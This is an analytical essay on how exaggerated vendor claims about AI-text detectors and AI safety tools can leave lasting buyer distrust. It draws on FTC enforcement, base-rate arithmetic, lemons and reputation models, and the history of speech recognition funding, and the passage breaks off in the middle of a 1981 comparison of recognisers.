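# How vendor overclaiming damages later uptake of trustworthy AI and AI safety tools

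## What counts as overclaiming, and what would show lasting damage

In September 2025 the University of Waterloo in Canada switched off the AI-text detector in its plagiarism checker, Turnitin. The university told staff in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) that "there are no products on the market" that detect AI text effectively. Within weeks, Jabarian and Imas (2025) reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that a rival detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on a test built around 1,992 human-written passages.

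An overclaim is a statement about what a product does that exceeds the seller's evidence, whether or not the seller knows it. Sellers of many AI products have overclaimed, including sellers of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Overclaims harm the buyers who believe them and may also harm other sellers. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an April 2025 agency announcement that misleading claims make it "harder for legitimate providers of AI-related products to reach consumers". Those providers include makers of AI safety tools, which are products and services that prevent, detect or measure harmful or false behaviour by AI systems. He gave no measurement of the effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an experiment on product labels, also describes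 lost trust as something that could happen "in principle".

Refusing a bad product is good sense. Lingering distrust, which continues after independent measurement shows that the product or its kind has improved, is harder to explain. Its effect would appear in uptake, which means buying a product, using it and acting on its output, so a school that pays for a detector but ignores every flag has not really taken it up.

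### Overclaims, fraud, honest error and vague praise

A claim is an overclaim when it goes beyond its evidence, and American advertising law also judges claims by their evidence. The FTC's policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. The agency applied that rule to Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as "98 percent" accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), Workado made its claim for all types of text, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. Even if 98 percent had been right for academic prose, the claim would have gone beyond its evidence. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order forbids it to make any advertising claim about its detectors'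 effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim "at the time it is made".

That last phrase separates an overclaim from an honest error. A seller who guesses has overclaimed, even if the guess is correct. If a seller tests a product fairly, reports the result for the material tested and later turns out to be wrong, that is an honest error.

Fraud also requires that the seller know the truth and intend to deceive. The Department of Justice alleges both in its charges against the founder of nate, a shopping app. Prosecutors say the founder knew that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent", restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and had hundreds of contractors in the Philippines complete purchases by hand. These allegations would have to be proved in court. Much overclaiming is more ordinary. At a panel on security products covered by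 eSecurity Planet, a former bank executive objected to the idea that sellers set out to make bad products, and blamed their dramatic claims on the pressure to market aggressively.

People often call overclaiming about AI "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes products that contain no AI from products whose makers exaggerate their autonomy or accuracy. Exaggeration matters more for later uptake, because the product exists and may improve.

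Lawyers call vague praise puffery. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a US appeals court on its two forms: boasting so inflated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and claims of superiority so general that they amount to opinion. "The most trusted name in AI safety" is puffery, whereas "Catches 99% of attacks" is a claim that a test could prove wrong. Whether a phrase counts as puffery can also depend on context. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) cites a case in which a seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The agency refused to treat the phrase as puffery because, alongside the seller's other exaggerations, it would lead buyers to believe that the antenna really was superior.

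Vague claims can still do harm. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, the label "AI-assisted" was enough to raise people's expectations of a product without improving their results. But people can measure how much a claim exaggerates only if the claim is checkable.

### Why the buyer of a safety tool cannot easily check

How long an overclaim lasts depends on how soon buyers can test it. They can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car repair. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. Sellers seem to use this advantage. The same review cites a Swiss study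 in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

A safety tool is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. After a year with no known attacks, they cannot tell whether the tool stopped attacks, nobody attacked, or an attack succeeded unnoticed. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, illustrates this with a burglar alarm. The owner can switch it on and hear it beep, but that does not show that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test the house would show little either, since real burglars look for whatever gaps the test missed.

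Grigg also argues that in security neither the seller nor the buyer has enough information to make a rational decision. In the usual economic account, which comes from George Akerlof's work on used cars, the seller knows whether the car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer does not. Grigg concedes that the evidence for his argument is anecdotal. If it is right, many overclaims about security products are not lies, and a regulator or journalist who searched the seller's files might find no true figure there.

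AI-text detectors are easier to check than some other safety tools, because anyone who has texts of known origin can test them. The University of Waterloo ran such a test, and Turnitin more than once marked human writing as 100% AI-generated. In daily use, misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a wrongly accused student will protest, while one whose AI-written essay passes will keep quiet. Buyers are therefore likely to learn about a tool's false alarms well before they learn about its misses, and their disappointment will tend to start with the false alarms.

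A buyer can instead look for a credible signal, which is an act that shows quality because it would cost a bad seller more than a good one. Printing "99% accurate" in a brochure is not a credible signal, because it costs both sellers the same.

### Error rates and the base rate

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or innocent cases that a tool flags. The false negative rate is the share of cases it should flag but misses. A typical detector gives each case a score and flags everything above a threshold. As Jabarian and Imas explain, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, while the false negative rate rises or at best stays the same. A seller can thus improve either rate by letting the other get worse, and Jabarian and Imas complain that published accuracy claims often rest on private data and a single threshold.

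The rates also depend on what the tester counts as a flag. Some detectors label a text "Mixed" when it seems part human and part AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted that label as a miss when the text was wholly AI-written. A tester who counted it as a flag would have reported a lower false negative rate for the same detector.

To judge how far to believe an alarm, a buyer needs both of these rates and the base rate, meaning how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases examined. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) examines how the base rate affects software that detects network break-ins. The following case uses figures from that paper.

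A tool scans 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are attacks. It catches all 20, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,980 events, or about 1,000. The security staff therefore receive about 1,020 alarms a day, of which about 2% are real.

The seller can truthfully call this tool 99.9% accurate, since it sorted about 999,000 of the 1,000,000 events correctly. But a tool that never raised an alarm would be useless and still be 99.998% accurate, since it would sort 999,980 of them correctly.

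The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks that the tool catches and f for the false positive rate. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, f decides almost everything. With 20 attacks among 1,000,000 events and a tool that catches them all, the results are:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
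|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 67% |

Catching fewer attacks lowers the share of alarms that are real much less than a higher false positive rate does. At the lowest false positive rate in the table, 58% of alarms are still real if the tool catches only 70% of attacks.

If the base rate were much higher, with attacks making up half of all cases, 99.9% of the same tool's alarms would be real. This matters because testers often use balanced samples. For example, Jabarian and Imas matched their 1,992 human passages with an equal number from each AI model. This is a sound way to measure the two error rates, which don't depend on the mix. But a university can't use it to work out what share of its own flags will be right, because that depends on how many of its students hand in AI-written work.

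A claim of "99.9% accurate" can be true and still be an overclaim, depending on what buyers take it to mean. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a seller whose words have two meanings to reasonable consumers is liable for the false one. A buyer could easily conclude that 999 in 1,000 alarms will be real, which the evidence in the worked case does not support. To avoid the overclaim, a seller has to give the false positive rate and the base rate the buyer should expect.

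### Four conditions for lasting damage

Overclaims are easy to find, and so are buyers who refuse AI products. Finding both in the same market does not show that one caused the other. A case counts as lasting damage only if it meets four conditions:

1. The claim exceeded the product's performance at the time.
2. Buyers found out and withdrew, either by cancelling or by ceasing to act on the product's output.
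3. Independent tests later showed that the product, or its kind, had improved.
4. Uptake then stayed low because of the earlier disappointment, and not because of price, law or a change of need.

An overclaim is defined by its lack of evidence, but the first condition deliberately depends on the product's performance, because an unsupported claim that happens to be true disappoints nobody. On the FTC's figures, Workado's detector easily meets the first condition. The second condition can take years to meet when the product is a credence good, and some buyers may never find out whether it performed as claimed.

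The third needs an early measurement and a later one, on comparable material, from someone with no stake in the result. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflict of interest, but Turnitin was not among the four detectors they tested. Their result is evidence about AI-text detectors in general, but it doesn't show whether the product that Waterloo dropped had improved. The improvement must also be large enough to matter to the buyer. If the network tool in the worked case halved its false alarms to 500 a day, 96% of its alarms would still be false, and staff who kept ignoring it would be responding to its current error rate rather than to past disappointment.

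The fourth condition is the hardest to show because it concerns a cause. Showing it requires knowing what buyers would have done if the seller had never overclaimed, which nobody can observe. Tests and sales records can settle the other three conditions, at least in principle. Buyers also tend to have several reasons for a decision. The University of Waterloo cites the detector's unreliability, its price in US dollars, and research that found such tools biased against students whose first language is not English. It adds that time is better spent on education than on policing. These other reasons might have been enough even if the detector had been reliable. The timing is also weak evidence, because the first version of the study by Jabarian and Imas is dated 26 August 2025, and a university that had consulted half a dozen committees and groups of deans had probably made up its mind by then.

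Low use alone is weak evidence of distrust, because people underuse good AI systems even when no seller has let them down. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, ran an experiment in which participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each one to an AI system chosen from a pool. In one version, participants saw full information about the quality of every system. They avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason, so low use of a good tool in a real market could also reflect ordinary caution. Participants may also have had bad experiences with other AI products, which the experiment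 was not designed to detect.

Better evidence would come from offering the same improved product, at the same price, to buyers whom an early product disappointed and to similar buyers who never used it. If the disappointed group buys less, lingering distrust is the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the best available evidence is the reasons buyers give and how soon they come back. The stated reasons can mislead, since an institution that drops a tool to save money may be more comfortable talking about the tool's faults.

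## Why distrust can outlast the fault that caused it

Economists and psychologists have worked out several ways in which sensible buyers can go on refusing a kind of product after it has improved. Sometimes the buyer is making a mistake that nothing corrects. In other cases the distrust is accurate, because overclaiming has left sellers with little to gain from making a better product.

### When good and bad sellers make the same claim

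Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses a small model of the used-car trade to explain why hidden quality hurts honest sellers. Cars in the model range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars worth 1 or less to them. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the better of the remaining cars, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

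Akerlof concluded that people who pass off bad goods as good drive out legitimate business, so the cost of dishonesty includes that lost business as well as what the cheated buyer loses.

Overclaiming can do similar damage to an advertised figure. Suppose that 30% of the safety tools on a market are good and that every good seller advertises 99% accuracy. How much the figure tells a buyer depends on how many bad sellers advertise it too. If c is the share of bad sellers who do, the chance that a tool with the claim is good is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × c):

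| Share of bad sellers who claim 99% | Chance that a tool with the claim is good |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 81% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 30% |

In the last row the claim is worthless, since the buyer already put the chance of a good tool at 30% before reading the advertisement. If a good tool is worth $100,000 to the buyer and a bad one nothing, the most a buyer should pay for a tool with the claim falls from $81,000 when one bad seller in ten makes it to $30,000 when all of them do. The buyer loses nothing on average at those prices. Honest sellers bear the loss, and at $30,000 an honest seller whose tool costs $50,000 to provide has to leave the market. Claiming less would not help, because a careful seller who advertised the 95% that its own tests supported would look worse than the bad sellers who advertise 99%.

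The market collapse Akerlof describes depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. If Grigg is right that sellers of security products cannot judge quality either, those with good tools have no particular reason to withdraw them. Akerlof also shows that when buyers and sellers make the same estimates of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects the average quality. The calculation about claims still holds, because it depends only on how many bad sellers make the claim, not on whether they know it is false.

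Markets also have defences, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, but only if they notice that the product failed, which is hard with a credence good.

A more serious limit in explaining lasting damage is that these calculations assume buyers always know the current share of good tools and are unaffected by past experience. Every seller claims to have a good tool, so if the share rose from 30% to 60%, buyers would see a 60% chance that any given claim was true, and demand would recover at once. The damage can last only if buyers are slow to learn that the share has risen or if something stops it from rising.

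### How newcomers inherit a bad record

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) offers a reason why the share might not rise. A collective reputation is what buyers believe about a whole group of suppliers and apply to each member, whatever that member's own record. Tirole applies the model mainly to corruption, but it describes buyers and suppliers of a service in general. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who are honest only when it benefits them. A buyer may find out that a supplier has cheated before, but cannot tell how long that supplier has been in business.

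In an illustrative version of the model, 40% of suppliers are honest, 10% are cheats and 50% are opportunists. Newcomers replace a tenth of suppliers each year, and a buyer has a 30% chance of learning about a supplier's past cheating. If the opportunists behave well, a supplier with a clean record will deal honestly 92% of the time. If they cheat, this falls to 48%, because most cheating goes unnoticed. A buyer who wants to be 80% sure of honest dealing will therefore trust clean records in the first case and ignore them in the second. Once buyers ignore clean records, opportunists gain nothing by keeping one, so distrust can sustain itself, just as trust can when opportunists behave well.

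Tirole then adds a single bad year, in which cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. Conditions return to normal the next year, but the suppliers who cheated have damaged their records and have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, yet buyers cannot tell them from older suppliers whose cheating has not been discovered. With the numbers above, even if every newcomer behaved honestly, a clean record would not be 80% reliable again until the eleventh year. Few opportunists would stay honest for ten years without reward if cheating were profitable enough. So the newcomers cheat too, the wait starts again for those who follow them, and buyers never regain their trust. A one-year crackdown on cheating would not help, because it would end long before buyers started to trust clean records.

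The trap depends on poor information about individual sellers. If buyers had a 90% chance of learning about past cheating, a clean record would already be 88% reliable in the first normal year, and newcomers would have good reason to protect it. Tirole also acknowledges having "no general result" that corruption rises more easily than it falls. The published version, Tirole (1996), sets out the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. A firm with a bad name can try dismissing its entire workforce, including honest workers, if it can afford to, but an industry does not have that option.

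Applied to AI vendors, Tirole's model describes a market in which products stay bad because buyers would not reward better ones. Such a market would not meet the third condition for lasting damage, independent evidence of improvement. In the model, lingering distrust affects only honest newcomers, whom buyers refuse because of what other suppliers did.

### Buyers who stop trying stop learning

In both models, buyers' beliefs about the market as a whole are correct. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explains how a mistaken belief can persist. People repeat what has worked for them and avoid what has not. A buyer who overrates a product keeps using it and discovers the error, but one who underrates it stops using it and so never sees the evidence that would correct the error. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect.

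Imagine a buyer who starts at even odds that a product will work on any given use, and who uses it only while the estimate stays above 30%, the point at which a use repays its cost. Assume also that the buyer begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is then (s + 1) / (n + 2):

| Results so far | Estimate | What the buyer does |
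|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Tries the product |
| One failure | 33% | Tries again |
| Two failures | 25% | Stops |
| Two failures, then one success | 40% | Would resume, but never makes the third trial |

If the product works half the time, one buyer in four will stop after two failed trials. Its maker may later raise the success rate to 95%, but those buyers will still estimate it at 25%. One more trial would very probably succeed and bring them back. Early luck matters a great deal, because a buyer whose first trial succeeds would need to see four failures before their estimate fell below 30%.

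The example leaves out several things that would weaken the effect. The buyer treats the success rate as fixed, whereas anyone who knows that software changes would give old failures less weight. The buyer also learns nothing from other users' experience. Finally, the buyer ignores the value of what another trial could teach, which can lead them to stop too early. If a success is worth 1, each use costs 0.30. After two failures, a third trial loses 0.05 on average. But it has a 25% chance of success by the buyer's estimate, and after a success each later use would gain 0.10 on average. The third trial is therefore worthwhile for anyone who expects to use the product more than twice afterwards. A forward-looking buyer would persist for longer than the one in the table, at least where trials are cheap. An institution that must sign a year's contract to get a trial has more reason to stop.

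Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even if buyers only try the product less after a poor start, rather than stopping completely. In one of his illustrations, the true average payoff is zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if the results so far are positive but only one more if they are negative. If the early average is +1, the ten later samples bring it down to about 0.17 on average. If it is −1, the single later sample brings it up only to about −0.67. Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones, and about 59% of learners end up underestimating the payoff.

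Denrell shows that most learners underestimate the option even when they weigh their evidence correctly, although the average estimate across all learners is right. The bias shrinks as learners gather more samples. He cites good experimental support for the effect in individuals, and a study that used it to explain how much risk company executives take. None of this evidence concerns purchases of AI products.

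A buyer could guard against the effect by reacting more slowly to failure, but Denrell and March point out that such a buyer would also stay longer with products that really are bad.

The effect also weakens when a product seems new. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* argues that mistaken low opinions take time to build up, so they harm familiar options more than similar new ones. A vendor without a history might therefore escape the distrust that an older rival has earned, unless buyers see it as part of a group they already distrust. A security team that abandons a tool may also lose the experience it would need to judge the next version. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) presents a model of a similar process, in which each acceptance makes a decision-maker's information more precise and each rejection returns that precision to a baseline.

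### How expectations colour judgement

So far, the buyer has judged results accurately but seen too few of them. But a seller's description may also change how people judge the same result.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by asking people to plan a trip with what they believed was an AI chat agent. Some participants read that the agent was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no description. Trained workers secretly typed the agent's replies without knowing which description, if any, each participant had read. The analysis covered 140 people. Those who had read a competent-sounding description rated their intention to keep using the agent at 3.42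 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 for those who had read an incompetent-sounding one.

The grander description does not seem to have led to disappointment, since the agent's usability ratings exceeded expectations in both groups. People who expected competence rated the agent at 3.10 before using it and 3.58 afterwards, while those who expected little went from 2.41 to 4.02. The experiment therefore shows that a grand description reduces the credit a system gets for doing well. It did not test a system that falls short of its description, which is the usual situation after an overclaim.

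A follow-up with 120 participants compared five descriptions of increasing competence. Intention to adopt was 4.42 when the service was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but most of the benefit came from the toddler description alone, which few sellers would choose. The sessions also lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, and participants stated intentions about a service they could not buy. Raising expectations can also help. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated a system higher after reading a positive review of it.

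Seeing a model make errors can reduce people's confidence in it, apart from any effect of how it was described. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done, using the students' application data. Some first saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched it perform. Participants who made forecasts and saw their own errors did not become significantly less confident in their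 own judgement.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, they still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. Even those who saw it do better tended to avoid it, although in one of the four comparisons the effect was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a seller who leads buyers to expect almost no errors takes a risk even with a good product, because every product will make some.

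People do not seem to distrust algorithms from the start. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave participants identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

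The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the 2015 studies with no experience of the model also preferred it, and that participants turned away from it only after seeing it err. They also cite work in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes, so the reaction is not universal. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided between preferring a human decision-maker and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Information about the algorithm persuaded a significant number of them to prefer it, but a significant number did not change their minds.

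Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This matters for safety tools because they go mostly to professionals. Sellers might keep these customers by letting them adjust the tool, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

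### Whether trust returns when a system improves

The statistical model in the 2015 studies never improved, so those experiments cannot show how people respond to improvement. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot that helped with construction tasks, including after it failed and apologised. When the robot delivered materials, average trust began at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot then displayed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In another task, trust recovered 38% of the loss after the same routine.

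The robot had not become more reliable in the meantime, so these people trusted it more because of an apology. This provides little evidence about lingering distrust, which concerns a product that has improved. *When Robots Say No* (2025) has a similar limitation. In that experiment, a robot teammate in a firefighting game withheld its help for 30 seconds and then either explained itself or did not. The rest of the game was the same for everyone, so the comparison tests the effect of the explanation, not of a change in performance.

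Apologies, explanations and promises also seem to restore less trust as failures accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments. It also reports that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler repair. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) likewise warns that promises can backfire when failures repeat. A vendor who says "the new version fixes this" is making such a promise. If buyers have heard it before and found it false, an honest seller who repeats it may do worse than one who offers a test and promises nothing.

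A direct test would improve the system between sessions and compare people who had used the poor version with people who had not. It would also need to let participants stop using the system. Laboratory participants usually have to continue, so they would see the improvement whether or not they wanted to. The buyer with two failures and an estimate of 25% would stop using the system and so would not see the improvement.

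### Hype also brings users

Sellers keep overclaiming even though the above suggests it may be bad for business. One explanation comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology influence its development. Bold promises attract investors, researchers and early customers, whose money and experience may then produce the promised product. On this view, a field whose members made only modest claims might never have raised enough money to improve.

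Khadpe and colleagues have some evidence for the part about customers. They asked 80 new participants how likely they were to try an agent, based only on reading about it. Interest averaged 2.95 out of 5 for competent-sounding descriptions and 1.50 for the others, even though the competent-sounding descriptions made people less willing to continue with the agent once they had used it. The researchers suggest that the seller present the agent as a professional but the agent introduce itself as a trainee, as a compromise.

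This is a good argument against assuming that hype does net harm to a field, but honest sellers can still be harmed. The seller who overclaims gains extra customers immediately, while the loss of trust affects everyone who makes a similar claim later, including sellers who gained nothing from the hype.

Chatbots are harder to reconcile with the idea of lasting distrust. Khadpe and colleagues review interviews with users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, who had expected much more than the assistants could do. After early failures, many used them only for simple tasks they were sure would work, and others gave up. ChatGPT and its rivals still found users, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion a week. Disappointment with one generation of a product therefore does not reliably reduce uptake of the next. Expectations exceeded performance, users withdrew and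 the technology improved, but uptake did not stay low, so this case does not meet the fourth condition.

A few explanations would reconcile this result with the mechanisms above. People may have seen chatbots as a new kind of product, so their distrust of voice assistants did not carry over. Some caution may also remain despite high use, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still not trust it with anything important. The most plausible explanation is that trying a chatbot was free and took a minute. In the worked example, a buyer who needed a 30% chance of success gave up after two failures. If a trial took so little money and time that a 5% chance was enough, the same buyer would give up only after 18 failures in a row. Friends and colleagues could also show each other their results, so people who had given up heard about the successes.

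### Why a free trial settles less for a safety tool

A free trial ends mistaken distrust only if the user can recognise a good result. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter can read the letter and judge it. A safety tool is harder to judge because the user sees no alerts most of the time, whether the tool works well or misses everything.

Users do notice false alarms. In the network-security example from the previous section, only about 2% of the tool's alarms were real. An employee who checked two of them would find both false 96% of the time, and might reasonably start ignoring the rest. Suppose the maker then cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, so that 67% of alarms were real. An employee who checked two alarms would now find both false only 11% of the time, but those who had stopped checking would have no way of noticing the improvement.

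Small trials are also poor at measuring rare errors. If one AI-text detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing and a better one wrongly flags 0.1%, a teacher who tries each on 50 human-written essays has a 61% chance of seeing no false flags from the worse detector and a 95% chance of seeing none from the better one. A trial with no false flags therefore does little to show which detector is better, although across 10,000 human-written essays the worse one would wrongly flag about 100 and the better one about 10. The teacher would need about 3,000 such essays to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error from the better detector.

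Some buyers could run a trial on that scale. A university that has kept thousands of essays from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 can be fairly sure that people wrote them. If its privacy rules allow, it could use them to measure a detector's false positive rate for little more than the cost of running the detector. Measuring misses is harder, because the university would also need AI-written essays that resemble what its students hand in, including any edits they make to avoid detection. A company buying a tool to catch attacks on its AI systems would find this harder still, because it would need realistic examples of attacks that nobody has yet tried on it.

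## Speech recognition, 1966 to the 1990s: funding lost, then regained through shared tests

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text or commands. It is much easier to judge than a safety tool, because speakers know at once whether it got their words right. Even so, the field went through twenty years of large promises and public disappointment. Researchers made many of the promises, and both government agencies and customers stopped believing them. An agency that pays for research is in effect a buyer, so the four conditions for lasting damage apply here too.

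### The ALPAC report

The distrust began in a neighbouring field, machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in three to five years. US agencies then paid for a decade of research without getting the systems they had hoped for.

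The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought they never would. As Hirst (2013) summarises the argument, translators must often choose between meanings, and the choice can depend on general knowledge that a computer could never have. In Bar-Hillel's example, "the box was in the pen", the pen must be a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen.

In April 1964 the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation (Hutchins, 1996). The committee reported in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. Most US funding for the subject soon ended, although Pierce's covering letter had recommended research on language itself and better human translation, with machine aids where appropriate.

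ALPAC was probably right about the systems of its day, but it misjudged where progress would come from. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) argues that the committee expected progress to come from detailed linguistic theory. The methods that eventually worked were statistical and drew on communication theory, which Pierce and his colleagues should have found very natural.

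### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that lavish science funding after Sputnik had drawn people into glamorous subjects for the money. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he added. He thought most researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers".

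Pierce's technical argument was that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English to type out ordinary speech. Speakers slur and drop sounds, and listeners fill the gaps because they know roughly what the conversation is about. He left open whether simpler uses might be worthwhile, but doubted it because people already managed well with keyboards and punched cards.

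John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drafted a reply that November. He said he could not answer the charge that researchers were selling glamour because Pierce had given no argument for it. He flatly contradicted the remark about mad inventors but admitted that he had not conducted a survey. Neither man offered evidence of how common deceit was.

McCarthy wrote that speech was worth pursuing because most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. He agreed that speakers often leave out sounds and that typing their words in standard English often requires understanding. But he said nobody yet knew how far a program could get with sound and grammar alone, and that even a rough phonetic transcript might be useful. Research on meaning could also contribute later. A computer that takes spoken commands can use information about which commands make sense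 at a given moment to work out what was said, as a human listener would. Recognisers of the next two decades relied heavily on this last idea.

McCarthy conceded one of Pierce's complaints, that the results of experiments were often obscure. "Regrettably, this is true," he wrote, adding that the fault often lay with the experimenter. Computer science was a young experimental field that had not yet worked out what counted as a good experiment. He urged researchers to plan their experiments to learn more than whether a method had worked.

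The two men also agreed about performance. Pierce estimated that recognisers were 95% accurate with small vocabularies and few speakers. McCarthy cited work by Raj Reddy, a speech researcher, in which a PDP-10 computer recognised 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, and he said that this was not good enough. At that rate, if errors are independent, a machine gets every word of a five-word command right only 77% of the time. Pierce saw no economic use for such a machine, but McCarthy expected one within a few years, once computers were ten times faster and could display the words they had recognised. No test available in 1969 could have settled their disagreement, because it was about the future.

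McCarthy also questioned Pierce's motives. He thought the letter, although it addressed researchers, was really aimed at their funders. He noted that Pierce had already ended speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories, and he called the ALPAC report a "hatchet job".

### ARPA's programme of the 1970s

In 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began a five-year project on speech understanding. It was the largest US speech recognition programme up to then. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticisms for a "funding winter" in speech and language research, but this is too simple for speech recognition.

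The agency's study group set a target to be met by 1976. A system should accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. A sentence counted as understood if the program responded correctly, even if it got a small word wrong.

One system, Harpy, met the target. Its main designer was Bruce Lowerre, a student of Reddy's at Carnegie Mellon University, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the project reported that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95% of its test sentences. A system from the research company BBN understood 44%, and one from System Development Corporation understood 24%.

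The programme had a target and an error rate but no common test. Each team had chosen its own task, so these figures do not show which team had the best recogniser. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point in a sentence, while BBN's allowed 196, and choosing among 196 candidates is much harder.

Harpy was also far from practical. On a PDP-10 it needed more than a minute of computing for each second of speech, and it understood only sentences that its grammar allowed. ARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers wanted. Histories of AI commonly list the project among the field's disappointments and mention the agency's frustration with it. Yet the project had met its specification, which was not an overclaim. ARPA could still reasonably have been disappointed if it had hoped for a machine it could talk to.

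### What sellers published and what testers measured

Companies had meanwhile begun to sell recognisers. Most required each user to record samples of every word, and many required a pause after each word. *Brief Status Summary for Automatic Speech Recognition* (1980) cites 99.5% accuracy for a Dialog Systems product in independent tests with heavy machine noise, but the tests used only five speakers and a 20-word vocabulary.

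George Doddington and Thomas Schalk of Texas Instruments published a comparison of seven commercial recognisers in 1981. They played every machine the same recordings of 16 people saying 20 words, the ten digits and ten commands, for a total of 5,120 test utterances. The share of words that each machine mistook for another was:

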